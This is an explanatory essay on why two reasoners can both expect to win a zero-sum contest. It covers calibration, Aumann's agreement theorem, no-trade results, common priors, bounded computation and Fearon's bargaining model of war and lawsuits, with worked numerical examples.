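# When two reasoners with limited computation both expect to win a zero-sum contest

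## What does it mean for both sides to expect to win?

In a zero-sum contest, the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, so one side gains only what the other loses. Examples include chess, two-handed poker, a formal debate with a single winner, and, ignoring legal fees, a lawsuit over a fixed sum. Both sides can expect to win such a contest. Suppose Anna and Ben are about to play a game that cannot end in a draw, and the loser will pay the winner $100. Each privately puts their own chance of winning at 70%. Only one of them will win, but neither has necessarily reasoned badly. Economists, political scientists and computer scientists have worked out when a pair of beliefs like this is sensible and when it is a mistake, and the answer depends a good deal on how much computing the players can do.

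In a zero-sum game, one player's payoff is always minus the other's, whatever the two players do (Etessami, 2026, *2-Player Zero-Sum Games and the Minimax Theorem*). If the payoffs always add up to some other constant, subtracting that constant from one player's payoffs makes the game zero-sum. A player's expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. Anna gives herself a 70% chance of winning $100 and a 30% chance of losing $100, so her expected payoff is 0.7 × $100 − 0.3 × $100 = $40. Ben gives himself the same chances, so he also expects $40. Together they expect to gain $80, although the game only transfers $100 from one of them to the other.

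Let p_A be Anna's stated chance of winning and p_B be Ben's. The excess is p_A + p_B − 1, which here is 0.4. It is positive whenever the two sides together claim more than a 100% chance, even if one of them expects to lose. If Anna says 80% and Ben says 30%, for example, the excess is 0.1. Fey and Ramsay (2007) make the same point in *Mutual Optimism and War* about two countries about to go to war. The countries need not both think victory more likely than defeat, as long as their estimates are inconsistent with chances that sum to one.

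### Beliefs and track records

In the standard model of belief, a reasoner starts from a prior, the probabilities it holds before receiving any private information. When it learns something, it revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule to get its posterior. Two reasoners have a common prior if they start from the same probabilities and differ only in what they have learned since. *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (Aaronson 2015) gives an example. A stranger is equally likely to be an old man, an old woman, a young man or a young woman. You learn the stranger's sex and I learn the stranger's age. If the stranger is an old woman, your posterior that the stranger is a woman is 100% and mine is 50%, even though we both updated correctly.

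A posterior depends on what its holder knows, so a single outcome can hardly refute it (unless it was 0% or 100%), but a long record can. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given probability p happen in a fraction p of cases. Meteorologists developed the idea to check forecasts of rain, according to *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026), and doctors now apply it to risk scores. For a well-calibrated score, 10 in 100 patients with an estimated risk of 10% should have the disease or go on to develop it (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, *Calibration*, 2019).

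### The averaging test

Suppose Anna and Ben play 100 games. In 60 of them Anna sees something encouraging and puts her chance of winning at 70%, and in the other 40 she puts it at 30%. If she is calibrated, she wins about 42 of the 60 and 12 of the 40, or 54 in all. Her average stated chance is also 54%, because calibration at every stated value implies that the average stated chance equals the overall rate of winning. (Van Calster and colleagues call this weaker property mean calibration.) Ben won the other 46 games. If he is calibrated too, his stated chances average 46%, regardless of what he saw before each game or whether it was related to what Anna saw, so the two averages sum to one.

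The general version takes one line. Let w_A and w_B be the fractions of games that each side wins. Then

average excess = (average p_A − w_A) + (average p_B − w_B),

because w_A and w_B always sum to one and drop out. Each bracket is one player's overclaim. If both players are calibrated, both brackets are zero over a long series. If the average excess is positive over a long series, at least one bracket is positive, and at least one side is miscalibrated. Conveniently, an observer can run this test without learning who won a single game.

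The excess in any one game lies between −1 and 1, so over 100 independent games between calibrated players, chance will rarely move the average excess more than 0.2 from zero. An average of 0.4 over 100 games would be strong evidence that at least one player is miscalibrated.

A positive average excess doesn't show whether Anna, Ben or both are overestimating their chances. An average of zero doesn't show that they are well calibrated, either. If Anna always gives herself an 80% chance of winning, Ben always gives himself 20%, and each wins half the games, both are badly miscalibrated even though the excess is zero every time, because their probabilities add up to 100%.

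A positive excess in a single contest, however, doesn't prove that either side has made an error. Fey and Ramsay describe a game in which each player rolls a fair die and sees only that die, and the higher number wins. Counting a tie as half a win, a player who sees a 5 has a 75% chance, since four of the six numbers on the other die are lower and one ties. When both players roll a 5, the excess is 0.5, though neither has made an error. Over all 36 equally likely pairs of rolls, the average excess is zero, because the positive excesses from high rolls cancel the negative excesses from low ones.

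Suppose a researcher records only the games in which both players rolled a 4 or higher, perhaps because nobody plays the rest. The average excess over those nine pairs of rolls is 0.5, even though both players are perfectly calibrated over the full set. The averaging test therefore needs a series of games that were not selected by how confident the players were.

Published work sometimes confuses the single case with the average. Both sides of one debate can put their chances above 75%, as the dice example shows, but *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) calls this "a logical impossibility". The evidence against the language models in that experiment is their average opening confidence of 72.9% across all the debates, which makes an average excess of about 0.46.

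Psychologists and economists have had the same argument about whole populations. Benoît and Dubra (2007), in *Overconfidence?*, imagine equal numbers of drivers with low, medium and high skill, whose chances of causing an accident in a given period are 4/5, 2/5 and 0. Sixty percent of the drivers have no accident, and by Bayes' rule each of them has a 5/9 chance of belonging to the most skilled third. These drivers therefore rate themselves better than average, and all of them are reasoning correctly. The drivers who did have an accident know they are not in the top third, so the average probability of being in it is 3/5 × 5/9 = 1/3, as it should be. Benoît and Dubra use the same reasoning to reject the economist Colin Camerer's claim that the managers of two firms with a common prior cannot each think their own firm is probably the more skilled.

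*Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?* (Benoît, Dubra and Moore, 2013) gives the general rule that people's stated chances of being in the top half of a population are consistent with rational belief exactly when they average one half. Counting confident people is a much weaker test, because almost everyone can rationally believe they are slightly more likely than not to be in the top half, provided the few others are nearly certain that they are not.

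### Where mutual confidence comes from

Anna's 70% and Ben's 70% could have three quite different origins.

Both sides can expect to win because each has private information. Suppose Anna holds three kings, Ben holds a low straight, and neither can see the other's cards. Each hand beats most hands, so both players have good reason to expect to win until they show their cards. Robert Aumann's agreement theorem, proved in 1976, implies that even with the cards hidden, ideal players with a common prior cannot keep different estimates of Anna's chance of winning once those estimates are common knowledge (both know them, both know that both know them, and so on).

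Limited computation is another reason both sides can expect to win. Anna and Ben look at the same chess position, and neither has any hidden information to reveal. Anna has followed a promising attack six moves deep, Ben has found a defence that seems to hold, and neither has time to check further. They could show each other their analysis, but they might then disagree about a position a few moves later.

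The last is bias in one's own favour. Anna and Ben have played 200 games and won 100 each. Both know the record and nothing has changed since, yet each puts their own chance of winning the next game at 70%. Both are overconfident in the sense that matters for contests, which is putting one's own chance of winning higher than one's record or position supports. Benoît and colleagues distinguish three kinds of overconfidence: excessive faith in the precision of one's beliefs, overestimation of one's own performance, and overplacement of oneself relative to others. Overplacement is the closest to Anna and Ben's case.

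In the averaging test, private information that is properly handled leaves the average excess at zero, while a bias shared by both players pushes it above zero. The effect of limited computation depends on the errors it causes. If Anna's misjudgements of chess positions favour her as often as they favour Ben, her record can look perfectly calibrated. But if she always examines her own attacking moves first and runs out of time before she reaches Ben's best replies, her errors will lean in her favour even though she isn't biased towards herself. An observer who sees only her stated chances can't tell these errors from bias. More thinking time would help with errors caused by limited computation but probably not with bias, so an experiment that varies thinking time could help separate them, though it would be hard to run on a lawsuit or a war.

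### Reasoners who cannot work everything out

Anna and Ben are bounded reasoners, meaning that they have limited time, memory and computing steps, and cannot work out everything that follows from what they know. Much of the formal theory of knowledge and choice instead assumes logical omniscience, the idealisation that whoever knows a fact also knows all its logical consequences. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) traces this assumption to a 1962 book by the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. Under it, a person who is offered a bet on some remote digit of π already knows the digit, as Oesterheld and Demski point out in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). But a real player can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White has a forced win, an example Aaronson gives in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). He estimates that perfect play on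 an ordinary board would take roughly 10^60 computational steps, a finite number but far too many to complete during a game.

A bounded reasoner has logical uncertainty about such a position, meaning that logic already determines the answer but the reasoner has not computed it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes this from ordinary uncertainty with the example of a computer whose program we know. We may be unsure of the output because the input was a coin toss we did not see, or because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even and we have not worked that out. Thinking harder can resolve only the uncertainty about the digit. The hidden hand of cards is like the coin toss and the open chess position is like the digit, although the paper notes that most practical problems mix the two kinds of uncertainty.

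Ordinary probability theory cannot represent uncertainty about the digit. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose that φ is true. A true mathematical claim follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2, and a claim cannot be less probable than something that implies it. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, and cannot give it the 10% probability that a sensible person who hasn't calculated the digit would.

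Likewise, the claim that White wins a given chess position with best play is either true or false as a matter of logic. A logically omniscient player would give it a probability of one or zero, and two such players could never disagree about it. If the players are computer programs that use no randomness, even the result of the actual game, including any blunders, is a logical fact about the two programs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) frames the problem of logical uncertainty as how to assign something like probabilities to statements that one has not yet proved or disproved. Calibration still makes sense for such probabilities. If someone gives 10% to "this digit is a 7" for each of a thousand distant digits, about a hundred of those statements should be true.

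### The value of a game

In a finite two-player zero-sum game, "best play" has an exact meaning, which comes from the minimax theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928. If players can choose among their strategies at random, with any probabilities they like, every such game has exactly one value, v. One player can guarantee an expected payoff of at least v against anything the opponent does, and the opponent can limit their own expected loss to at most v. The amount one side can guarantee clearly can't exceed the limit the other can impose, and von Neumann proved that the best guarantee and the lowest limit are equal.

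If v is the highest chance of winning that Anna can secure, Ben can secure 1 − v, so the two chances add up to 1 and their excess is zero. Therefore, they cannot both have a method that secures 70%. Suppose each of them secretly turns a coin to heads or tails, and Anna wins if the coins match. The value of this game is one half, and either player can secure that by tossing the coin instead of choosing. If both still expect to win 70% of the time, each believes they can predict the other's choice, and at least one of them is wrong.

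The value of the coin game can be found quickly. In general, finding a game's value from its full table of payoffs is a linear programming problem, and Etessami notes that good algorithms exist for solving these. But the table for chess would need a row for every complete plan of play, with a reply to every position that could arise, and nobody can write it down. Chess still has a value, but two players who know all the rules can disagree about what it is.

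## Why can ideal reasoners not both knowingly expect to win?

Even with unlimited computing power, two players can both have good reason to expect to win if each holds cards the other can't see. But Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem shows that players who share a prior can't disagree about their chances once their estimates are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on. Economists have since proved similar theorems about bets, which apply directly to zero-sum contests.

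### A game with two hidden numbers

Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin in private. Alice's toss gives her a number x, either 0 or 1, and Bob's gives him a number y in the same way. The player with the higher number wins. If the numbers are equal, a referee tosses another fair coin to decide. Both players know these rules, but each sees only their own number.

Suppose both have a 1. To Alice, Bob is equally likely to have a 0, in which case she is certain to win, or a 1, in which case she has an even chance. She therefore puts her chance of winning at 3/4. Bob reasons the same way and puts his own chance at 3/4, so the excess is 1/2.

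| Numbers (x, y) | Alice's chance, given both numbers | Alice's estimate of her own chance | Bob's estimate of his own chance | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | −1/2 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the average excess is zero, as it must be for calibrated players. At (1, 1) each player expects to win, but neither knows that the other does. As far as Alice can tell, Bob's estimate of his own chance of winning could be 3/4 or 1/4.

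If both players now announce their estimates at the same moment, each can work out the other's number. Alice would have announced 1/4 if she had a 0, so Bob can infer from her 3/4 that she has a 1, and she can infer the same about him. Both now know the numbers are equal, so both estimates fall to 1/2. One exchange is enough in this game, but in others the players may have to announce and revise many times.

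### Aumann's theorem

Aumann's model has a finite set of states, each of which specifies everything relevant that the players might be unsure about. In the game above, the states are the four pairs of numbers. Each player's information partition divides the states into groups, based on what the player can observe. The player can tell which group the true state is in but cannot tell apart the states within that group. Alice's groups are {(1, 1), (1, 0)} and {(0, 1), (0, 0)}, and Bob's are {(1, 1), (0, 1)} and {(1, 0), (0, 0)}.

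A player knows a fact if it holds at every state in the player's current group. Common knowledge also depends on what the players would think possible at other states. At (1, 1), Alice thinks (1, 0) is possible. At (1, 0), Bob would think (0, 0) possible, and at (0, 0), Alice would think (0, 1) possible. Let M be the set of all states that chains like this can reach from the true one. A fact is common knowledge if it holds at every state in M. Before the announcements, M contains all four states. Alice's estimate of 3/4 is not common knowledge then, because she would have a different estimate at (0, 0). After the announcements, M contains only (1, 1).

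Anna and Ben are two players with a common prior. By the agreement theorem, if it is common knowledge that Anna gives an event E probability a and Ben gives it probability b, then a = b.

The proof takes only a few lines. M consists of whole groups of Anna's, because a chain that reaches one state in a group reaches the rest. In each of these groups G, her posterior for E is a, which means that

Pr(E and G) = a × Pr(G).

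Summing these equations over all of Anna's groups in M gives Pr(E and M) = a × Pr(M). But M also consists of whole groups of Ben's, so the same steps give Pr(E and M) = b × Pr(M). Since Pr(M) is positive, a and b are equal.

The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson (2004) explain the idea behind the proof informally in *Are Disagreements Honest?* Suppose Anna forgets everything except that the true state is somewhere in M. She would still know that she had a good reason for the estimate a, though not what the reason was, so she would still estimate a. If Ben forgot just as much, he would still estimate b. They would then have the same information and the same prior, so a must equal b.

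Let E be the event that Anna wins. If it were common knowledge that each player gives themselves a 70% chance, Anna would give E a probability of 70% and Ben would give it 30%, which the theorem rules out. A similar result holds even if the players don't know each other's exact estimates. The averaging test shows this when applied to possible states instead of a series of games. The average of p_A over M, weighted by the prior, equals Anna's chance of winning given M, and the same average of p_B equals Ben's. These two chances sum to one, so the excess, p_A + p_B − 1, averages zero over M and cannot be positive at every state in M. With a common prior, it can therefore never be common knowledge that the players' estimates of their own chances sum to more than one.

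### Why the bet finds no taker

The same argument works for money. Let f be the amount Ben pays Anna, which is negative in states where Anna pays Ben. Suppose it is common knowledge that both expect to gain. Then Anna's expectation of f is positive in every one of her groups in M, so the average of f over M is positive. Ben's expectation of −f is positive in every one of his groups, so the average of −f over M is also positive. But the two averages add up to zero, so they can't both be positive. Morris (2020), in *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, credits this result to a 1983 paper by James Sebenius and John Geanakoplos.

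In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982), Milgrom and Stokey had already proved a more general theorem about markets. Their traders can own different things, dislike risk to different degrees and even disagree about how likely different payoff-relevant events are. The theorem needs three conditions. No trader likes risk for its own sake. Before any private information arrives, there is no way left to make one trader better off without making another worse off. And the traders agree about how likely each piece of private information would be, given the facts that affect their payoffs. Under these conditions, if someone proposes a trade after private information arrives, and it is common knowledge that the trade is feasible and that nobody would rather refuse it, then every trader is indifferent to it. If all of them strictly dislike risk, the only such trade is one in which nothing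 changes hands.

To see why, suppose some trader would strictly gain. Then the traders could have signed a contract before the information arrived, under which they would carry out the trade if the state turned out to be in M and do nothing otherwise. That contract would have made one of them better off and nobody worse off, although by assumption no such opportunities were left. (The condition about interpreting information is needed because this contract depends on private signals. It allows the traders to replace each payment with its average, given the facts that matter, at no cost to anyone.)

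Milgrom and Stokey's example of a one-dollar bet shows how much reasoning the theorem demands. A signal takes one of five values, with these probabilities:

| Signal | Probability of this signal and a win for Anna | Probability of this signal and a win for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Anna cannot tell 1 from 2 or 3 from 4, and Ben cannot tell 2 from 3 or 4 from 5. If the signal is 3, Anna knows only that it is 3 or 4, so she puts her chance of winning at 0.20/0.30, or 2/3. Ben knows only that it is 2 or 3, so he also puts his chance at 2/3. If they think no further, they both bet.

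They would both bet even if they thought one step further. Anna considers whether Ben would want this bet. If the signal is 3, he puts his chance of winning at 2/3, and if it is 4, he puts it at 5/9. He would accept either way, so his acceptance gives her no new information. Ben reasons similarly about Anna. At this point both expect to win and each knows that the other does too, yet they share a common prior and have made no arithmetic mistakes.

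The bet stops being attractive once both players follow the chain of reasoning to its end. If the signal were 1, Ben would know it and refuse, because his chance of winning would be only 20%. So if Anna knew only that the signal was 1 or 2, Ben would accept only at 2, where her chance is 25%, and she should refuse. By the same logic, Ben should refuse when he knows only that the signal is 4 or 5. Anna, who knows that it is 3 or 4, can work out that Ben will accept only at 3, where the odds are even. Neither player expects to gain, and even a slight dislike of risk would lead both to decline.

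### From missing bets to a common prior

If players share a common prior, it cannot be common knowledge that both sides of a bet expect to gain. The converse is also true on a finite set of states, where the players' beliefs fit a common prior if no bet would give every player an expected gain at every state. According to Morris, this converse first appeared in his 1991 thesis, which he published in 1994, although a 1990 paper by Robert Nau and Kevin McCardle already contained it implicitly. Yossi Feinberg proved it independently in 1996, using the minimax theorem for zero-sum games.

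Samet (1998) gave a short geometric proof in *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets*. In each of her groups, Anna has a list of probabilities for all the states, which can be treated as a point in space. Any prior she could have started from is a weighted average of these points, so her possible priors form a convex set. Ben's form another, and a common prior is a point that lies in both. If the two sets do not meet, a flat surface separates them. Its equation has one coefficient for each state, and subtracting a suitable constant from these coefficients gives the payments in a bet that Anna expects to gain from in every one of her groups, and Ben in every one of his.

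In the two-number game, a small departure from a common prior is enough for both players to expect to win. Suppose that when Alice has a 1, she thinks there is a 60% chance that Bob has a 1, while all the other beliefs stay at 50%. No single prior fits these beliefs, because the others require all four states to be equally likely, and then Alice's 60% should be 50%. Now consider a bet in which Bob pays Alice $9 at (0, 0) and $7 at (1, 1), and Alice pays Bob $8 at (0, 1) and $10 at (1, 0). Alice expects to gain 50 cents if she has a 0 and 20 cents if she has a 1. Bob expects to gain 50 cents whatever he has. Both would accept the bet whatever numbers they have, and this is common knowledge.

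In the five-signal game, by contrast, no such bet is possible, because some common prior fits whatever nonzero probabilities Anna and Ben assign to the states within their groups. *Common Priors and Uncommon Priors*, Hellman's 2012 doctoral thesis, includes joint work with Samet that explains the difference. If making any player better informed would break the chains that connect the states, every such set of beliefs fits a common prior. If some player could be better informed without breaking the chains, as in the two-number game, hardly any set of beliefs fits one, and an arbitrarily small change in the beliefs can destroy the fit.

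Feinberg (2000), in *Characterizing common priors in the form of posteriors*, proved the converse for infinite sets of states under a technical condition called compactness, and showed by example that the converse can fail without it.

The betting test is also hard for an outside observer to apply, because it depends on what is common knowledge. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, considered an observer who learns the players' beliefs, their beliefs about each other's beliefs, and so on up to some finite level. If the players' priors differ but rule out the same states, another finite model with a common prior always matches everything the observer has learned. So an observer who finds that Anna and Ben both expect to win, and that each knows it, cannot conclude that their priors differ. Both of these things were true of the players in the five-signal game, who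 had a common prior.

The theorems also hold approximately when priors are only nearly the same. Hellman, in *Almost Common Priors*, defines a measure δ of how far the players are from having a common prior, and shows that they cannot commonly know that each expects to gain more than δ times the largest payment in the bet. If δ is 0.1, for instance, Anna and Ben cannot commonly know that each expects to gain more than $10 from a $100 bet, so they cannot commonly know that both put their own chances above 55%. For both to claim a 70% chance, and so an expected gain of $40 each, δ would have to be at least 0.4. As the players acquire more information, δ either shrinks or stays the same.

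### Should reasonable people share a prior?

If Anna and Ben announce their estimates, revise them as far as they can, and still both expect to win, the most likely remaining explanation under the ideal theory is that they have different priors. People disagree about whether that explanation is acceptable.

Cowen and Hanson point out that Aumann's assumptions, other than the common prior, can be weakened without much effect. For example, if the players are nearly certain of each other's estimates, instead of having full common knowledge of them, their estimates must still be close. Different priors, however, allow unlimited disagreement. Cowen and Hanson think that people typically disagree because each of them starts out believing, without much evidence, that they reason better than others. Yet people criticise this habit in others, such as a judge who hears a case in which he has an interest.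 Cowen and Hanson therefore call typical disagreements dishonest, meaning that people break rules of reasoning to which they hold others, not that they lie about what they believe.

Part of their evidence comes from surveys. They cite one in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, but Benoît and colleagues showed that counting confident people is a weak test. Stronger evidence comes from a survey in which almost half of sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. If they meant that they were more likely than not to succeed, the average claimed chance among all those surveyed was at least about one in four, far too high for a large profession with only ten such places.

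Hanson has a separate argument about where priors come from, which Cowen and Hanson summarise. Suppose Anna was born more optimistic about her own chances than Ben is about them. Some process, such as genetic inheritance, gave each of them their prior, and Anna can ask how likely it was to give her a different one. Hanson calls her beliefs about this process a pre-prior, and he argues that her actual prior should be what she gets by updating the pre-prior on the fact that she received this particular prior. If she thinks the process was just as likely to have swapped their priors, the two priors should be the same. Their priors about who will win should also agree if both players think the process had nothing to do with who will win. To go on disagreeing, they would also have to disagree about the origins of their priors. Siblings would find this particularly hard, since each had almost the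 same chance of inheriting any given genes.

In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson takes the opposite side. He had expected to find that ordinary people fail to agree because agreement takes too much talk or computation. His results suggested otherwise, so he concluded that the assumption of a common prior was wrong, even as an idealisation. He gives the example of five-year-olds at Sunday school, who are not updating a shared prior over all possible religions. He also asks what could determine the one prior that everyone ought to have. Human genes cannot, because a prior that covers everything must include the possibility of having an extraterrestrial's experiences, and the extraterrestrial would then have as good a claim to set the prior as we do. Mathematics does not obviously determine it either. One proposal gives more probability to experiences that a short computer program could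 generate, but which programs are short depends on the programming language.

Aaronson replies to Hanson that working out what you would expect under another person's prior is very different from adopting that prior. He suggests that Alice and Bob's different priors are part of what makes them different people. He does not think all priors are equally rational, but he doubts that exactly one prior is rational.

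Aaronson's argument is a good reason to doubt that people share a prior about religion or politics, but it matters less for two players who keep score. The averaging test applies to Anna and Ben wherever their priors came from. Aaronson's argument may excuse them for starting with different priors, but if their combined claims stay too high, they can't both be accurate. The argument matters more for a contest that happens only once, such as a particular war, because no record will ever show whose prior was better.

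The philosopher Harvey Lederman raises a different objection in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*. Aumann's proof requires the players not only to have a common prior but also to commonly know which prior they share. Lederman imagines two players, Evens and Odds, and six states, numbered 1 to 6. Evens always has a uniform prior and learns which of {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6} contains the state. Odds learns whether the state is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}. In the first three states he has the same uniform prior as Evens, but in the last three he has a different prior, which gives state 5 a probability of 4/9 and every other state 1/9.

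Suppose that Evens wins if the number is even. In every state, she puts her chance of winning at 1/2, and Odds puts it at 1/3. In states 1 to 3, Odds considers the three numbers equally likely, and only one is even. In states 4 to 6, his prior gives the group a probability of 6/9, of which the two even numbers together have 2/9. Both estimates are common knowledge because they are the same in every state. Odds puts his own chance at 2/3, so the players' estimates of their own chances add up to 7/6, an excess of 1/6. This happens even in state 1, where the players have the same prior. They don't have common knowledge that they share a prior, because Odds thinks the state might be 3, and in state 3 Evens would think it might be 4, where Odds has the other prior.

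No single prior fits both players' beliefs across all six states, so the example does not contradict the theorems. But it weakens a common argument for applying them to people, which starts from the idea that rational people with the same evidence should have the same beliefs. Lederman notes that this idea supports at most the claim that rational people share a prior, not that they know they do. He adds that knowing they share some prior would not help them unless they also commonly knew which one. Cowen and Hanson avoid the problem by treating priors as common knowledge by definition, which is standard in the models but a strong assumption to make about two litigants.

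### What the theorem assumes about computation

Lederman deliberately assumes that his players know every logical truth, because disagreement between such players is more surprising. Bounded reasoners cannot meet this assumption or several others, such as that each player averages exactly over all the states they consider possible. Aaronson points out that if a state consists of n yes-or-no facts, the prior covers 2^n states, far too many to average over when n is 10,000. He also raises a puzzle about self-reference. The state of the world has to include what the players know, so a player whose brain stores n bits may need more than n bits to reason about the possible states of both brains. He leaves this puzzle unresolved, although he expects only a small part of each brain to matter to any one conversation.

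Cowen and Hanson reply that Bayesian players need not be logically omniscient, because a model can include "impossible possible states" in which, say, a false theorem is true. But the players must still share a prior over the enlarged set of states and average over it exactly, which is harder than before. Hanson also has a theorem about agents with limited computing power who try to approximate Bayesian reasoning.

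| Assumption | Does limited computation remove it? |
|---|---|
| The contest is zero-sum | No, because the rules fix the payoffs |
| The set of states is finite (or, for some versions, compact) | No |
| The players have the same prior | Not by itself: two copies of one program can start out alike, though neither could list the whole prior |
| The players commonly know which prior they share | Not by itself: Lederman's doubts apply to players with unlimited computing power too |
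| The players learn only true things, and commonly know this | No |
| The players know what they know and what they don't, and commonly know this | Partly: a player may not have worked out which states the evidence rules out |
| The players know every logical consequence of what they know | Yes |
| Each estimate is an exact average over the states that the player considers possible | Yes, except in very small problems |
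| The players commonly know that both calculate in this way | Yes, because it is no longer true |
| The players commonly know each other's estimates | No, because they can announce them, though drawing the right conclusions from an announcement takes computation |

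## What changes in a zero-sum contest when both sides expect to win?

If Anna and Ben each put their own chance of winning at 70%, and neither will revise that estimate, each expects to gain $40 from a $100 bet, though the actual payoffs still add up to zero. With a stake of S dollars, their expected gains add up to 2S times the amount by which their two probabilities sum to more than 1 (here, 0.4). Higher stakes therefore look good to both of them, although opponents in a zero-sum contest should never both want the same change.

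### Selling tickets to both sides

A third party can profit from the excess. For $69 each, Carol offers Anna a ticket that pays $100 if Anna wins and Ben a ticket that pays $100 if Ben wins. Each thinks their ticket is worth $70, so both buy. Carol collects $138, pays $100 to the winner and keeps $38, whoever wins. The most she could charge is $70 a ticket, for a profit of $40, which is the excess times $100.

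Carol can profit on one game even if neither Anna nor Ben made a mistake. In the game with two hidden numbers, a player who holds a 1 correctly estimates a 75% chance of winning. Suppose that before every game Carol offers each player a $74 ticket that pays $100 if that player wins. In a quarter of the games both players hold a 1, both buy, and she makes $48. In half of them only one player holds a 1, and that player buys a ticket and always wins, so Carol loses $26. In the remaining quarter nobody buys. On average she loses $1 per game, because calibrated players buy only when the ticket is worth more to them than its price. To make a steady profit at fixed prices, she needs customers who overestimate their chances.

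Carol could try to avoid the losing games by selling only when both players want to buy. But then, as in the no-bet theorem, Alice would take Bob's willingness to buy into account and refuse to pay $74.

### When opponents want the same thing

Two players have strictly competitive preferences if, whenever one prefers x to y, the other prefers y to x, where x and y can be gambles or certain outcomes. Zero-sum games satisfy this condition, and Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024) prove a general form of the converse in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*. If two players' preferences over all randomised ways of playing a game are strictly competitive, the game becomes zero-sum once we multiply one player's payoffs by a suitable positive number and add a constant. Game theorists had relied on this claim since the 1950s, but nobody published a proper proof until 2009.

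Anna and Ben both want to raise the stake from $100 to $200, because this raises each player's expected gain from $40 to $80. Their preferences about the stakes are therefore not strictly competitive. If Anna had put her chance at 55% and Ben his at 45%, the same change would have raised her expected gain and his expected loss from $10 to $20, and he would have objected.

Once Anna and Ben have fixed the stakes, the excess over 100% in their combined estimates may make no difference to how they play. Suppose their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 140% for every combination of moves. Any change of moves that adds a point to Anna's estimate then takes a point off Ben's, so their interests are still completely opposed. The excess then affects only decisions about the game as a whole, such as whether to play and for how much.

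If the excess depends on the moves, the players can also share a preference about how the game is played. Suppose Anna and Ben are playing for a $100 prize, and each secretly chooses a sharp or a quiet opening. If both choose sharp, each expects to know the resulting positions much better than the other does. If both choose quiet, each expects a smaller advantage. If they choose differently, both consider the game even.

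| | Ben plays sharp | Ben plays quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Anna plays sharp | Anna says 80%, Ben says 80% | Anna says 50%, Ben says 50% |
| Anna plays quiet | Anna says 50%, Ben says 50% | Anna says 65%, Ben says 65% |

Each percentage is a player's estimate of their own chance of winning. A player's security level is the highest chance they can guarantee whatever the opponent does. By her own numbers, Anna can guarantee 60% by playing sharp one time in three. If Ben plays sharp, her chance is 1/3 × 80% + 2/3 × 50% = 60%, and if he plays quiet, it is 1/3 × 50% + 2/3 × 65% = 60%. She can't guarantee more, because Ben could hold her to 60% by also playing sharp one time in three. Ben's numbers give him a security level of 60% too, so each believes they can secure an average of $60 from a prize of $100. Their real security levels add up to 100%, so at least one of them can't guarantee 60%.

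The minimax theorem applies to any table of numbers, accurate or not, so the game Anna believes she is playing still has exactly one value, and so does the game Ben believes he is playing. Linear programming can find both values. But they no longer have to add up to 100%, because they come from different tables.

More of the theory fails if Anna and Ben know each other's numbers and still keep their own. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player would gain by switching alone. In a zero-sum game, each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, and Anna's strategy from one equilibrium combined with Ben's from another is also an equilibrium. *Rank Reduction in Bimatrix Games* (2019) lists these among the properties that strictly competitive games share with zero-sum games. The opening game has neither property. It has three equilibria, and each player expects to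 win 80% of the time if both play sharp, 65% if both play quiet, and 60% if both mix as above. If one plays sharp and the other quiet, each would gain by switching alone, so that pair is not an equilibrium.

Anna and Ben would both be happiest if both played sharp, so Anna would gladly tell Ben that she is going to play sharp, and he would gladly tell her the same. In a real zero-sum game, revealing a move in advance can never raise the payoff a player can guarantee.

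### When no deal is possible

Many contests cost money to fight. Such a contest isn't zero-sum, because fighting leaves the two sides with less in total than if they divided the prize peacefully. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) uses this to frame the central puzzle about war, which is why two countries would fight when they could agree on the likely result and save the costs.

Let V be the prize, and let c_A and c_B be the costs of fighting. Anna expects p_A × V − c_A from a fight, so she will reject any smaller share. Ben will reject anything below p_B × V − c_B. They can divide the prize only if these two minimum demands add up to V or less. No deal is possible, then, when

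(p_A + p_B − 1) × V > c_A + c_B,

or, in words, when the excess times the prize is greater than the joint cost of fighting.

With a prize of $100 and costs of $10 each, a deal is possible if the excess is at most 0.2. If each side puts its chance at 55%, each demands at least $45, and any split that gives Anna between $45 and $55 works. At 60% each, only an even split works. At 70% each, both demand at least $60, so no deal is possible. They fight, each expecting to net $60 on average, but only $80 remains between them after costs.

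A small disagreement matters more when the stakes are high, because the excess multiplies the prize. If the prize were $1,000 and fighting still cost each side $10, an excess above 0.02 would rule out a deal.

The condition also assumes the sides can divide the prize and don't enjoy risk for its own sake. Fearon thinks prizes are rarely indivisible by nature. The Franco-Prussian War, for example, began with a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. The two candidates could in principle have taken turns, or one side could have paid the other, though alternating kings would have been politically unworkable.

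Fearon points out that the same condition applies to lawsuits. Suppose a plaintiff sues for $100, a trial costs each side $10, and each puts its own chance of winning at 70%. The plaintiff expects to gain $70 − $10 = $60 from a trial and won't settle for less. The defendant expects to lose $30 + $10 = $40 and won't offer more. According to Fearon, early economic studies explained costly trials by such conflicting expectations, while later ones traced the expectations to private information about the strength of each side's case.

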